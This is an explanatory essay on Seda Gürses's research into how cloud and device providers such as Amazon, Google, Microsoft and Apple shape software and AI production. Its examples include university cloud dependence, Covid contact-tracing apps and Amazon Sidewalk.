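# Seda Gürses and the Programmable Infrastructures Project: cloud, big tech and the production of AI

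## The programme and its account of how software is now produced

Seda Gürses is a computer scientist and associate professor at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where she leads the Programmable Infrastructures Project. The project studies how a few companies, above all Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple, came to control the clouds, operating systems and end devices on which other organisations build and run digital services. A cloud is a set of data centres whose owner rents out computing power and software tools over the internet. Gürses and her colleagues use the term *computational infrastructure* for all of this, including end devices such as phones and smart speakers. Their central claim is that whoever runs this infrastructure sets many of the terms on which everyone else makes software, and that services using artificial intelligence (AI) are produced in the same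 way as other software.

TU Delft's *Programmable Infrastructures Project* studies "programmable infrastructures", which its page defines as the political, economic and technological vision of putting computational infrastructure onto common infrastructures, such as a public health system. The project's stated objective is to find ways of shaping that change so that societies keep democratically managed infrastructures that serve the public interest.

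The project was under way by June 2022, when Gürses and the designer Femke Snelting spoke at a seminar that appears among its early news. Its members come from different fields. Donald Jay Bertulfo worked on global value chains at the Asian Development Bank before starting a doctorate on agile software production. Agathe Balayn studies the harms of machine learning, and Corinne Cath is an anthropologist who wrote an ethnography of the Internet Engineering Task Force, one of the oldest bodies in internet governance. Thijmen van Gend and Nishant Shankar have technical backgrounds, and by autumn 2024 TU Delft also counted Bernd Kasparek as a member. In *Misguided*, Balayn and Gürses (2024) credit AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values in the algorithmic society, and the Swiss Fondation Botnar for funding.

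Gürses came to the subject from privacy engineering, the study of how to find and handle privacy problems while building a system. In a September 2016 talk, *Privacy Research Paradigms, Privacy Engineering and the Agile Turn*, she asked whether the way companies produce software might be an important part of privacy research. She outlined three changes: from boxed software to services, from the waterfall method to agile programming, and from the personal computer to the cloud. *Privacy after the Agile Turn* (Gürses and van Hoboken, 2018) developed this outline into an argument, and most of the group's later work builds on it.

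### From boxed software to services

An organisation that bought boxed software paid in advance for a particular version and ran it on its own machines. Updating it was a nuisance, and the seller had little means of knowing how the customer used it. In the 2016 talk, Gürses contrasted Microsoft Word, a boxed product, with Office 365, a service. Under the service model, the provider's server does most of the processing, and the user's device needs only a "thin" client, a light program that connects to the server. The customer pays by subscription or by use.

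The move to *software as a service* lets the provider record use of the program as it happens, because that use passes through the provider's server. The provider also runs the program itself, so it can change the program for every customer without asking any of them to install anything. Customers who stop paying have no old version to keep using.

Services also contain other services. In Gürses's example, a website for making photo albums may use outside suppliers for log-in, payments and maps. Its developers may also add services for their own purposes, such as analytics or tools that record how visitors move through the site. Each supplier publishes an interface that lets other programs call its service, but keeps the inner workings private.

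Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020), in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, examined how this affects a designer's control. Their example is a system that bills people for road or electricity use without learning the details of each person's habits. A real provider would more likely rent storage from one service and computation from another, each with its own team and release schedule, whereas privacy researchers usually assume that one team builds the whole system. Even if both services protect the data they handle, the fact that the billing system calls them can reveal how many clients it has, and no single designer can rule out this leak.

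### From waterfall to agile production

In the waterfall method, a team works through six phases in order: specification, design, development, verification, deployment and maintenance. Programmers began proposing lighter methods in the 1980s and 1990s, and these became known as agile after the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* of 2001. An agile team releases a small working piece of software, sees how it performs, and repeats the process. A cycle may last weeks, but some teams release several times a day.

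There were good commercial reasons for this. Kostova and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance takes 60 per cent of software costs, and that 60 per cent of maintenance goes on adding functions to old programs. On those figures, more than a third of software spending goes on adding to existing programs, so a method that makes changes cheaper is very valuable. Customers also benefit because they get improvements without waiting for the next version.

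Agile production depends on observing users. In an A/B test, the provider gives different users different versions and compares what they do; in a canary test, it tries a new version on a small group first. Gürses and van Hoboken argue that data about users thereby becomes part of making software, whether or not the provider could sell it. Even a provider with no advertising business would therefore have reason to monitor its customers. In a 2018 talk, *Protective Optimization Technologies (POT)*, Gürses went further and described digital systems as layers of technology run according to "objective functions", numerical targets that guide the choice of features, the use of cloud services and the growth of the user base.

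The organisation that adopts the service (the *deployer*, a term the group shares with the European Union's AI Act) therefore relies on something that keeps changing. Several versions may be running at once, and none of this is visible from outside the interface. Gürses and van Hoboken argue that this also causes problems for privacy regulation, which assumed that production has a clear beginning and end and that one can say which party is responsible for what. The first assumption fails when software is released continuously, and the second fails when services are bundled together.

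An essay in *Logic* magazine's issue on clouds presents the history of agile as a long struggle between managers, who wanted software work to be predictable, and the developers who did the work. This is compatible with Gürses's account, but the essay focuses on the programmer under supervision, while Gürses focuses on the deployer and its public at the end of the release cycle.

### From owned machines to clouds and their accessories

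Anyone can, in principle, practise agile production on their own machines. Doing it for thousands of customers takes servers that can grow with demand, plus tools for testing, monitoring and releasing, and most organisations rent these. Renting has an accounting attraction, which a draft glossary entry, TITiPI's *Computational Infrastructure*, spells out: an organisation exchanges a large investment in equipment for a running expense, which frees cash now and makes it more dependent later. (TITiPI is The Institute for Technology in the Public Interest, which Gürses runs with Snelting, Miriyam Aouragh and Helen Pritchard.)

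The group argues that the cloud is only half of the infrastructure, because a digital service needs a client as well as a server. *The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2024) describes Amazon's Echo speakers and Ring cameras as "accessories" of Amazon's cloud. An Echo gives its owner less freedom to tinker than a personal computer did. The owner can change certain settings, but the device needs a connection to Amazon's servers to function, and Amazon can repurpose it by remote update, as it did when it added such devices to its Sidewalk network. According to Balayn and Gürses, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet dominate the server end, and the same three plus Apple dominate the operating systems of client devices.

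This last step adds a layer of dependence, because a company that has power over the deployers who rent its software may itself depend on another company's cloud. The group uses the term *production environment* for the tools, services, methods and machines used to make and continually change software. *Infrastructural power* is the ability to set the conditions under which others make and deliver their services. It differs from the power that comes from holding data, so a company can have a lot of infrastructural power while knowing little about any individual user.

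### The postal chatbot

Balayn and Gürses illustrate how software is now produced with the example of a missing parcel. National postal services used to answer customers' questions at the counter, then through websites and phone menus. They bought, commissioned or built the software for these to fit their own operations, often at great cost, and many of the projects failed. Vendors of subscription services promised to spare them this trouble. Customers' questions now go to a chatbot, which depends on a chain of suppliers.

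The post office is the deployer. Its name is on the website, and its customers hold it responsible. It gets the chatbot from a *provider*, in this example Salesforce, an American company that rents out business software. Salesforce may have adapted a large language model (AI that produces text in reply to text) by training it further on the post office's data. The model belongs to another provider, say OpenAI, and Salesforce uses it as a service. OpenAI needed Microsoft's Azure cloud and NVIDIA's chips to train the model, and perhaps workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to label or write training data.

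If OpenAI updates its model and Salesforce misses the update, the chatbot may start to produce nonsense about missing packages, or answer some groups of customers and not others, even though the post office has changed nothing. The post office may be unable to tell which supplier caused the problem or when the change took place, and if it does find out, it may lack the power to contest a supplier's business decision. Problems can also start further down the supply chain, for instance if a supplier saves money on data labelling and the errors appear in the post office's replies. A correction for unfair treatment that works with today's services can fail when one of them changes.

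Balayn and Gürses write, "What is specific to AI in all this? Not a lot!" They grant that AI models bring distinct harms because their outputs are partly random, and that retraining a model can replace much programming when a provider wants to customise a service. But they regard this as a further development of agile production, so they want regulators to look at the production environment.

The chain has changed slightly since they described it. The Information (2026) reported in *AWS Joins Superagent Race* that in April 2026 Amazon Web Services became able to sell OpenAI's models to its cloud customers for the first time. A company like Salesforce or a post office can therefore get the models from a second large cloud provider. This weakens Microsoft's position in the example more than it weakens the argument, because the second provider is another of the same three companies.

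The example is hypothetical, full of "may", and describes no actual postal service. It is useful because it spells out how, given these contracts and update practices, a change at one end can damage a public service at the other without anyone in between deciding that it should. Conceptual analysis cannot establish how often this happens or how bad it is when it does. That would require counting supplier changes and the failures that followed across many deployers, and comparing the results with organisations that kept their software in-house. The comparison matters because the old way of producing software had problems too, as Balayn and Gürses's own remarks on failed projects show.

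Suppliers do change their terms. *Microsoft Opens a New Front in the Fight Over Data for AI Agents* (The Information, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft blocked partner companies from connecting their data-management tools to Power BI, a program that nearly all Fortune 500 firms use to analyse their operations. This is the kind of event one would expect from the theory, though a single dispute between software vendors is little evidence of what happens to post offices.

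### How Salesforce acquired its hold

The theory also needs to explain why deployers stay. If customers could leave without difficulty, a provider would gain very little power from being able to change the service. *Engineering infrastructural power over software production* (Bertulfo and Gürses, 2026) addresses this question through the history of Salesforce from its founding in 1999 to the late 2000s. Bertulfo and Gürses object that the literature tends to treat the power of cloud companies as an accomplished fact. They draw on the trade press of the time, investor reports, technical documents and interviews with early employees. They also use the memoir of the chief executive, Marc Benioff, which they check against the other sources.

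Salesforce sold software for keeping track of customers and sales. In the late 1990s, some firms offered to host such programs for clients to use over a network. Many of these hosts ran packages that other companies had written, typically with a separate installation for each client, and so had to wait a year or two for the vendor's next release. Salesforce wrote its own program and put its clients on one shared system, using only software to keep their data apart. This arrangement, which engineers call *multitenancy*, let Salesforce add a client without a new installation and update everyone at once, on its own schedule.

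Large companies disliked that they could not customise Salesforce's program much or decide when to update it, and they worried that a breach would expose many clients together. The collapse of the dot-com boom changed their minds, at least in part, because it cut their technology budgets and made a cheap subscription look better than an expensive installation. But the collapse also nearly made the subscription a problem for Salesforce, because clients who paid monthly could leave at any month's end. Salesforce had charged $50 per user per month, with the first five users free. It now offered that price only to clients who signed for a year and paid up front, and charged more for monthly billing. Early employees later credited the advance payments with bringing the company into positive cash flow within a year, and Bertulfo and Gürses find its 2003 annual report consistent with that.

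Salesforce's response to complaints about customisation gave it a more lasting hold on its clients. From 2002 clients could rename tabs and alter their screens by changing settings in Salesforce's system, but they could not change the program's own logic. In 2003 the company released tools that let outside developers extend its product. In 2007 it launched Force.com, which came with its own programming language, Apex, and let clients build and run whole applications on Salesforce's machines. Salesforce had now become a production environment for other people's software. When its contract runs out, a client that has written its own applications in Apex has much more to move than one that has only used Salesforce's program.

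The history supports the view that infrastructural power took years of work and could have failed. It also shows clients objecting and getting some of what they asked for. But it covers only one, very successful company. Bertulfo and Gürses say that they aimed for depth rather than generalisability and do not treat Salesforce as representative. Their account ends with the platform of the late 2000s, and the company's position has changed since. Salesforce's architects now list the rise of public cloud providers, which invested heavily in infrastructure, among the reasons the company had to reconsider its platform.

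An earlier version of the article was discussed at two events in March 2026 under the title "The Cloud is a Factory", taken from an essay by the software historian Nathan Ensmenger on what cloud computing has in common with industrial production. The first was a public lecture, AlgoSoc's *Cloud Capitalism* (2026), in which the sociologist Devika Narayan of the University of Bristol traced how a fairly contained computer industry grew into a "tech" sector with influence over many others. Gürses and Aouragh joined her for the debate. The next day, up to 30 people met for AlgoSoc's *Workshop* (2026), which the Delft project co-hosted as the first of a series. Participants had read four unfinished papers beforehand and spent the day discussing how to improve them. The papers were Bertulfo's, one by Narayan on the large cloud companies, one by Viktorija Morozovaitė on European innovation, and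 one by Anushka Mittal on the contracts that govern access to computing. Any right a post office has to be warned before its chatbot changes would be in such a contract.

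## Public institutions that depend on big tech: universities and contact tracing

Outsiders can check whether a university relies on Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In *Heads in the Clouds*, Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues (2023) did this for nearly 600 universities in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Austria and Switzerland, and for the *Times Higher Education* top 100, which overlaps with the national samples. Their data run from January 2015 to October 2022. Gürses was one of eight authors, five of them at Delft. The lead author, Tobias Fiebig, works at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany.

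### Counting universities' cloud use

The method relies on the domain name system, which translates a site's name into the numerical address of a machine. When someone looks up a name, their internet provider's server returns a stored answer if it has one and otherwise forwards the query. Some providers let the company Farsight Security record the answers to forwarded queries, without recording who made them.

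Fiebig and colleagues searched these records for names under each university's domains, found the address behind each name, and checked whose network it belonged to that month. They counted a university as a user of Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud if at least one name led to a machine at that company. For email, they looked up which servers receive the university's mail. For learning management systems, the sites where students hand in work and see their grades, they checked whether a name under the university's domain redirected to one of four commercial vendors. A professor's private Gmail account does not show up, because it is not under the university's domain.

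The results are a lower bound, since the records miss any name that nobody looked up through a participating provider. The results also show only whether a university uses a cloud, not how much, so one forgotten test server at Amazon counts the same as a complete student records system.

By October 2022, 87 per cent of the American universities had names pointing to all three companies, up from 30 per cent in January 2015. British and Dutch universities more often combined Amazon and Microsoft, though just over half also used Google. The share of universities using any of the three rose from 2 to 49 per cent in Germany, from 14 to 43 per cent in France, from zero to 59 per cent in Austria and from 36 to 86 per cent in Switzerland. The Swiss figures fit poorly with the paper's abstract, which includes Switzerland among the countries making only a "limited move to clouds".

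The figures for particular services are easier to compare than these percentages, which do not all measure the same thing. The table gives the share of universities using each kind of cloud service in October 2022, except for the American email figure, which the paper dates to 2020.

| Country | Cloud email | Cloud learning system | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85% | 75% | 82% |
| United Kingdom | 70% | 56% | 44% |
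| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Austria | 26% | 6% | 41% |
| Switzerland | 21% | 7% | 79% |
| France | 9% | 0% | 42% |
| Germany | 2% | 0% | 60% |

The countries fall into two groups on email and learning systems but not on Zoom, which a larger share of German than of British universities used. Many German universities also ran their own video software. About 72 per cent had domain names that suggested BigBlueButton, an open-source program for video lectures, compared with about 10 per cent in the United States. Outside video, Fiebig and colleagues found no clear jump in cloud use during the pandemic. Universities had been moving to the cloud for years, and 144 of the 260 American ones already used Zoom in December 2019.

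*Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, listed possible reasons why German universities host their own services, including a strong tradition of academic self-government, data centres that had long served research and teaching, and a national research network whose operators helped one another. Both versions also argue that universities moved further to the cloud in countries where managers run them more like businesses. Their evidence is the early use of Skype for Business, which they treat as a sign of centralised, corporate-style computing. This evidence is thin, and the paper itself calls the explanation a conjecture.

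Several Dutch universities moved their email to Microsoft between late 2018 and early 2020. In a 2019 letter, the justice ministry told parliament that negotiations had resolved the privacy concerns about Microsoft's cloud products. TU Eindhoven cited this letter when it explained its move. In this case, a settlement about data protection removed an obstacle to greater dependence on Microsoft.

### From dependence to academic freedom

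The privacy argument starts from students' lack of choice. The university chooses the learning system, and a student who objects can avoid it only by studying somewhere else. European data protection law lets a university rely on grounds other than consent, such as its public task, so it may never ask students for permission. The university may not know where the data go, because a cloud service often includes dozens of other companies' services. Fiebig and colleagues did not measure these data flows, but the high figures for email and learning systems show that the problem, where it exists, affects most students in three of the seven countries.

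The link between dependence on cloud providers and academic freedom is less direct. In 2020 Zoom prevented staff and students at New York University from using its platform for a guest lecture about censorship by Zoom and other technology companies. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing code, restricted accounts in Iran, Crimea and elsewhere to comply with American sanctions. If the provider of a university's learning system did the same, it could in effect decide which students the university can teach. Fiebig and colleagues also imagine a cloud provider hinting that it would rather not do business with a university whose researchers keep criticising it. Moving to another provider could cost millions and interrupt teaching, so the university might pressure its researchers instead.

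The paper reports no case of a provider acting this way. The authors accept this and ask whether academics are willing to run the risk that one could. That is a reasonable question, but the measurements do not help much in answering it. They establish that many universities would find it hard to leave their providers. Showing an effect on research would require comparing what scholars publish, or avoid publishing, at more and less dependent universities. The differences between countries would make such a comparison possible, but the paper does not attempt it.

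Better evidence supports the milder claim that providers change their terms. Google ended its free unlimited storage for universities, and academics at the University of Washington and the University of Utah reported new limits of 100 terabytes per institution.

Self-hosting has its own problems. Cloud companies employ more security staff than a university can, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to get mail from their own servers accepted by Gmail and Outlook. The University of Osnabrück's head of computing said running its own systems was cheaper and made the pandemic easier to handle, but the university had invested in the necessary skills for more than a decade. Fiebig and colleagues treat this as a single case and call for independent comparisons. They also acknowledge writing the paper with tools hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

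Some Dutch academics have since tried alternatives to big tech. AlgoSoc's *When Big Tech rules universities* (2026) reports on a panel, without Gürses, where Natali Helberger described AlgoSoc's pilot with Nextcloud, an open-source tool for sharing files and working together. Helberger credited technical support and a university culture of looking for solutions, and asked policymakers for simpler procedures and dedicated funding.

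### Contact tracing on other companies' phones

Gürses saw first-hand how decisions about Covid contact tracing were made, which network records cannot show. In March 2020 many health services could no longer interview infected people and warn their contacts fast enough. Researchers proposed using phones for part of this work, and Gürses joined the group behind DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing). *Deploying decentralized, privacy-preserving proximity tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022) describes how its 17 authors, from several institutions, helped deploy apps in Switzerland, Germany, Portugal, Belgium and Estonia.

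Under DP-3T, each phone creates a secret key and replaces it every day by the rule SKₜ₊₁ = H(SKₜ). SKₜ is the key for day *t*, and H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse, so someone who gets today's key cannot work out yesterday's. The phone uses each day's key to compute a set of random-looking codes, then broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order, each for *L* minutes. If *L* is 15, a day needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 codes. Nearby phones store the codes they receive, along with the day and the signal strength.

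When a user tests positive, the health authority authorises the phone to upload its key for the first day on which the user was probably contagious. The phone then picks a new random key, so that nobody can link its later codes to the uploaded key. Other phones regularly download the uploaded keys, recompute the codes and look for them in their own lists. A phone that finds enough matches at close range warns its owner.

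In DP-3T, the server has no record of who met whom. In the centralised design that Singapore pioneered, the server issues the codes and does the matching, so whoever controls it can identify users and reconstruct their contacts. Singapore later gave its police access to the data. The version of DP-3T with the smallest downloads also had a privacy weakness, because anyone who had recorded codes could link those of an infected user over the contagious days. Another version prevented this but needed larger downloads.

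All this requires a phone to broadcast and listen over Bluetooth while it is in someone's pocket. Apple restricted what ordinary apps could do with Bluetooth in the background, because constant use drains the battery and an app that listens all day could also track people. It had a less restricted interface, but this worked only with Apple's own beacon format and so could not reach Android phones. The address of a phone's Bluetooth hardware also has to change along with the codes, or an observer can follow the phone. No app could solve this by itself, so the designers needed the makers of the operating systems to help with both problems.

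Apple and Google responded by building a very similar protocol, the Google and Apple Exposure Notification framework, into their systems. It differed from DP-3T mainly in generating a fresh key each day instead of deriving it from the previous day's key. More than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas used the framework, and they were downloaded at least 90 million times.

Health authorities still ran the apps, but the companies decided which apps could use the framework and what information those apps received. The first version of the framework calculated exposure itself and gave apps only a summary. Epidemiologists in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted to add up a person's exposure over a day, which the framework did not allow. Their apps worked around this by querying it repeatedly, and warnings arrived up to eight hours late until the companies changed the framework. Owners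 of older iPhones such as the iPhone 6 had to wait six months for support, and some lost interest.

Apple and Google had a security reason for another early restriction, which makes it hard to treat every such decision as an abuse of power. The framework would not release a day's key until the day was over, so apps had to arrange a second upload the next day. If a key is public while its codes are still valid, someone can rebroadcast them and cause false alarms.

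The companies' version has other points in its favour. By supporting only a decentralised design, the companies made it difficult for any government to build a register of its citizens' contacts, including governments that people had good reason to distrust. They also produced a common standard within months. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledge the companies' speed and resources, but object that two firms could settle questions of public health policy on their own. They want app delivery, updates and notifications to depend less on the makers of operating systems.

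I find this the clearest example of infrastructural power in Gürses's work, because Apple and Google set the terms for contact tracing without needing to know who had met whom.

The group later studied a related pattern at Amazon, which it called the "PET paradox". The account of contact tracing comes from people who designed the protocol and disagreed with some of the companies' choices, and it includes no interviews with Apple's or Google's engineers. It also discusses at length problems that had nothing to do with either company. Many health systems consisted of disconnected databases, and staff had to pass authorisation codes to patients by phone or text message. Troncoso and colleagues found that these human steps were the least reliable part of the system in most countries.

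### Dutch public services in 2025 and 2026

The university measurements stop in October 2022. More recent figures from outside Gürses's group cover other Dutch public services. In *Stacking Up*, a TU Delft master's thesis without Gürses on its committee, van der Wal (2025) reports that municipalities' reliance on software as a service for their main tasks rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 70 per cent in 2025. This increase is directly relevant to the theory of agile production because a municipality that rents its software also accepts that the supplier can change it.

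In January 2026, DutchNews.nl's *Fresh call to put critical data out of reach of US cloud* reported that the public broadcaster NOS had found 98 per cent of local councils and 92 per cent of hospitals connected to at least one American cloud server. As with the universities, a single connection is enough for an organisation to be counted. NL Times reports a narrower NOS finding that is more informative about daily work, that 69 of 97 essential organisations used American email services. The Dutch Court of Audit concluded in January 2025 that central government had little insight into its own use of the cloud, according to AMS-IX's *Argument map on non-European cloud services presented to parliament*.

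Dutch politicians mostly worry about American access to data. When the American company Kyndryl wanted to buy Solvinity, which manages the platform behind the national log-in system DigiD, three citizens asked a court to make the state end its contract if the sale went through. The judge refused, but the government then prohibited the takeover, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). Having a Dutch owner makes DigiD less exposed to American law, but does not by itself give a municipality any say over when a supplier changes its software, which van der Wal treats as a separate problem.

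Moving away from the large clouds also carries risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* argues that systems on these clouds are generally safer and more stable than isolated ones, because the providers can pay for maintenance and security that many governments cannot match. It also cites the Amazon outage of October 2025, which disrupted British banking services.

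### The .nl registry and the administration of justice

Gürses's group has studied what happens inside an organisation that is preparing to move. AlgoSoc's *Ecology of programmable infrastructures in the context of the administration of justice* describes a postdoctoral project at Delft and Tilburg, from 2023 to 2026, on how clouds and mobile devices change public organisations and whether existing digital policies deal with the effects. The researcher is Corinne Cath, who works with Gürses and Linnet Taylor of Tilburg, according to TU Delft's *C.J.N. (Corinne) Cath PhD*.

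The paper that AlgoSoc lists under its justice theme, *Cloud drift* (Cath, 2026), uses documents and 13 interviews to study SIDN, the foundation that manages the Dutch .nl internet domain. In January 2024 SIDN announced that it would move part of its domain registry to Amazon after decades of running it in-house. Cath argues that even planning such a move changes an organisation. Knowledge of the cloud supplier's products displaces knowledge of the organisation's own task, the supplier gains control over the production environment, and managers begin to think like sellers of software that must grow.

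*Clouds Over Public Infrastructure* (Cath, 2025) reports that SIDN was already favouring Amazon specialists in its hiring before the move. It describes other changes, such as a gradual alignment with Amazon's priorities, as risks. Cath was also a party to the dispute, having publicly criticised the plan with security expert Bert Hubert in February 2024. The interviews can show how people at SIDN understood the change, but it is hard to tell how much of it the cloud caused without comparing SIDN with a similar registry that stayed in-house.

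In *Clouded judgments* (2026), Ferrari Braun and Cath interviewed staff and managers at news organisations in France and the Netherlands and reached similar conclusions about the organisations' loss of independence. The study is part of AlgoSoc's work on media. Cath had by then moved to the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19.

The government reluctantly approved the SIDN plan in January 2025, but parliament voted unanimously to halt it two months later. Cath's *The Internet's Resilience and the Cloud* describes the present outcome as part migration and part European solutions. Belgium may provide the missing comparison. ARTICLE 19's *Netherlands* reports that the Belgian registry, DNS Belgium, announced in December 2025 that it would leave Amazon for European providers by 2027. If Cath is right that the commercial cloud model matters more than the supplier's nationality, the move should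 do little to bring technical knowledge and control back into the registry.

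## Interviews with manufacturers that joined Amazon Sidewalk

Makers of door locks, leak detectors and parcel trackers need a cheap way to connect their products to the internet. In the United States, Amazon offers them Sidewalk, a free network that runs on Echo speakers and Ring cameras in other people's homes. For *The PET Paradox*, published in final form in 2026, van Gend and colleagues interviewed manufacturers that had joined Sidewalk. PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption, which limit the collection or use of data through a system's design. Engineers developed them to protect people from powerful companies and states, but van Gend and colleagues argue that Amazon used them to become more powerful.

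The study is about connected devices, not AI. It contributes to Gürses's wider argument because the interviewees had changed their products to suit another company's infrastructure and could describe what that involved.

### From a leaking basement to Amazon's cloud

When a sensor detects water in a basement, it encrypts its reading with a key it shares only with the manufacturer's server. It then encrypts the result again, along with routing information, using a key it shares with Amazon's Sidewalk Network Server, and sends the packet by radio. Amazon says the maximum range is about half a mile.

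A neighbour's Echo, acting as a *gateway*, receives the packet. The Echo checks the packet's format and whether Amazon has blocked the sensor, adds a third layer of encryption, and forwards the packet over the neighbour's wifi. The Network Server removes the two outer layers, authenticates the sensor and routes the message to the manufacturer's server. The message travels through IoT Core, a service that manufacturers can also use to manage and monitor their devices, according to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The manufacturer's server removes the last layer, and the owner of the basement gets a warning by phone.

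The neighbour never learns whose sensor it was. Sensors and gateways also change some of their identifiers every 15 minutes, but Amazon also keeps permanent ones, which it needs to send messages back. Amazon promised Canadian customers that nobody, including Amazon, can read the data in transit. But seven of the eight manufacturers interviewed ran the receiving server in Amazon's cloud, so once a message arrives, these manufacturers have to trust Amazon as their host.

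### How Echo speakers became gateways

Amazon presented Sidewalk in September 2019 and described a pilot with 700 gateways in Los Angeles. Journalists raised privacy concerns, and a year later Amazon published a white paper on how it would protect users. In June 2021 it updated Echo and Ring devices across the United States to act as gateways unless their owners opted out. Amazon had emailed Echo owners a month earlier, but wrote in the subject line only that Sidewalk was coming soon. It put a notice in the Echo and Ring apps a week before the launch. CTV News' *Own an Echo?* reported that almost no one seemed happy with the arrangement and that many people might not know they could opt out.

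Amazon thus avoided the cost of building a network. The owners had already bought the gateways, and they pay for the electricity and the internet connection. Amazon limits Sidewalk to 500 megabytes of each customer's data a month, but more than 80 million devices take part. In January 2024 an Amazon executive said the network covered 95 per cent of the American population. For a time Amazon asked owners of new devices to opt in, but its March 2025 white paper describes an opt-out system again.

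Amazon repeated the opt-out launch in Canada and Mexico in February 2026. iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Sidewalk Arrives in Canada Feb. 26* (2026) reported that Canadian owners began receiving notices about a month ahead. Amazon planned to expand to the European Union, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Japan later that year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *At CES 2026, Ring and Amazon Push Security Into the Background* (2026).

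Van Gend and colleagues identified 16 outside manufacturers that joined Sidewalk. Fifteen of them design products for businesses or public bodies, though Amazon describes Sidewalk to consumers as a community network that helps neighbours find lost pets. Only nine of the 15 also sell to consumers. One manufacturer makes sensors for water utilities, so an Echo that someone bought to play music may be relaying a utility's meter readings.

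How much this harms the owner is debatable. In an early assessment, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online security threats, saw no substantial additional risk for people who already trusted Amazon with their camera footage, though it warned that faulty gateway software might let an attacker in. Van Gend and colleagues are more worried about new uses of the network, such as tracking people. Two stalking victims have sued Amazon and Tile, which makes tracking tags, arguing that Sidewalk's coverage was vital to the stalking.

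### Who the researchers interviewed

The study began as a master's thesis, which Bertulfo and Gürses coached. Van Gend (2024), in *Privacy*, had already concluded that Sidewalk affected manufacturers more than consumers. Amazon publishes no list of the companies that use the network, so the researchers searched for them and found 16. They invited 94 executives, department heads and senior engineers through LinkedIn. Eight agreed, each from a different company. The researchers also spoke to an executive who had not adopted Sidewalk and was prominent in the industry around LoRaWAN, another long-range radio protocol.

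The interviews took place between November 2023 and January 2024. Two researchers coded each transcript, and the team compared what it heard with Amazon's technical documents, its terms for developers, marketing material and press coverage.

The researchers interviewed eight companies, half of all the adopters they found, which is good coverage of a small group. The interviews provide little information about companies that read Amazon's requirements and decided not to join. The researchers expect the sample to be biased in Sidewalk's favour, which makes the complaints more believable and the praise less so. They also approached 13 Amazon employees and got no reply, so they can describe what Amazon required but have to infer why. They did not test the privacy protocol quantitatively or measure Sidewalk traffic, so their account of what Amazon can see is based on Amazon's documents and the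 interviews.

### What Amazon can see

Amazon compares Sidewalk to a mail carrier who never opens the letters. Amazon can still see where messages go and how often they come, just as a mail carrier can with letters. The table gives a few examples from a much longer list that van Gend and colleagues compiled.

| Data about a sensor | Visible to Amazon | Visible to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of its messages | No | Yes |
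| Which gateway it used, and where | Yes | No |
| The sensor's own location | Yes | Yes |
| Battery level | Yes | Yes |
| Number of messages | Yes | Yes |
| Average size of messages | Yes | Unclear |

Amazon needs some of this data to check that the network works, but it can also use the same data to see which manufacturers' products are selling and how people use them. One interviewee thought that Amazon could work out how often customers trigger a device and use this to plan the battery of a competing product. Two interviewees expected Amazon to use what it learns about demand in this way, and two were certain that it did. They were thinking of how Amazon has used sales data from other sellers on its shopping site to copy popular products.

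Most of the manufacturers were not very worried about Amazon. Five thought that it would stay out of their line of business or that they could beat it. One said, "Bring them on!" Several expected Amazon to enlarge the market for everyone, even if it sold similar devices. Three thought that encryption would keep Amazon from learning much or that the knowledge was not worth stealing. The list of visible data contradicts the belief about encryption.

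In January 2026 Ring introduced its own Sidewalk sensors, with functions similar to those of other manufacturers' existing products. Van Gend and colleagues do not claim that Amazon used Sidewalk data to develop them. Ring's first smart lock followed in October (Bishop, 2026, *Ring's first smart lock ditches the key and adds a dial*). Two Sidewalk adopters, Level and Primax, also sell smart locks. Ring already made video doorbells and would have had little need for competitors' data to come up with the idea of a lock, so the launch confirms only that Ring competes with companies that adopted Sidewalk.

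### Chips, factories and servers

Amazon requires each device to receive its own keys and certificates in the factory. The manufacturer buys a small piece of hardware that signs the certificates. It sends this hardware to Amazon for programming and then to the factory, where workers connect it to a computer on the production line. Many factories have no computer there. An interviewee called the procedure "a big step up in security" and expected smaller companies to need time to get it running. The factory also has to send Amazon a log of the devices it makes.

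Sidewalk devices can use only certain processors, because the processor must have a protected area for encryption and enough memory. Manufacturers choose from five approved development kits. One interviewee said that devices must also run FreeRTOS, an operating system that AWS maintains. That requirement came after the interviewee's company had joined, so the company had to rewrite its software. Four interviewees said that Sidewalk needed relatively powerful and expensive hardware, which is a particular problem for cheap consumer products.

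Manufacturers must provide security updates for at least four years after they ship the last device. They also have to install Amazon's Sidewalk updates within a set period. Amazon can change its rules, audit companies again and withdraw their access. Its terms forbid manufacturers from monitoring how well Amazon's services perform. Some checks, including a factory inspection and questions about whether a start-up had enough money to survive, went beyond the published process.

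Amazon did not apply these rules evenly. One company skipped part of the approval process because someone there knew a person leading Sidewalk. Another nearly gave up because the hardware upgrades were not worth it, and Amazon wrote special software for it that does not use the full security scheme. This exception for a commercially attractive partner suggests that the requirements did not serve only to protect users.

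All Sidewalk traffic also has to pass through AWS. "There's no option for the data not going to AWS," one interviewee said. Manufacturers can then send the data on to another cloud, such as Microsoft's Azure. One manufacturer called moving data a largely solved problem, while another said it was doable but took extra work. The requirement therefore gives manufacturers a reason to use more of Amazon's cloud without forcing them to do everything there.

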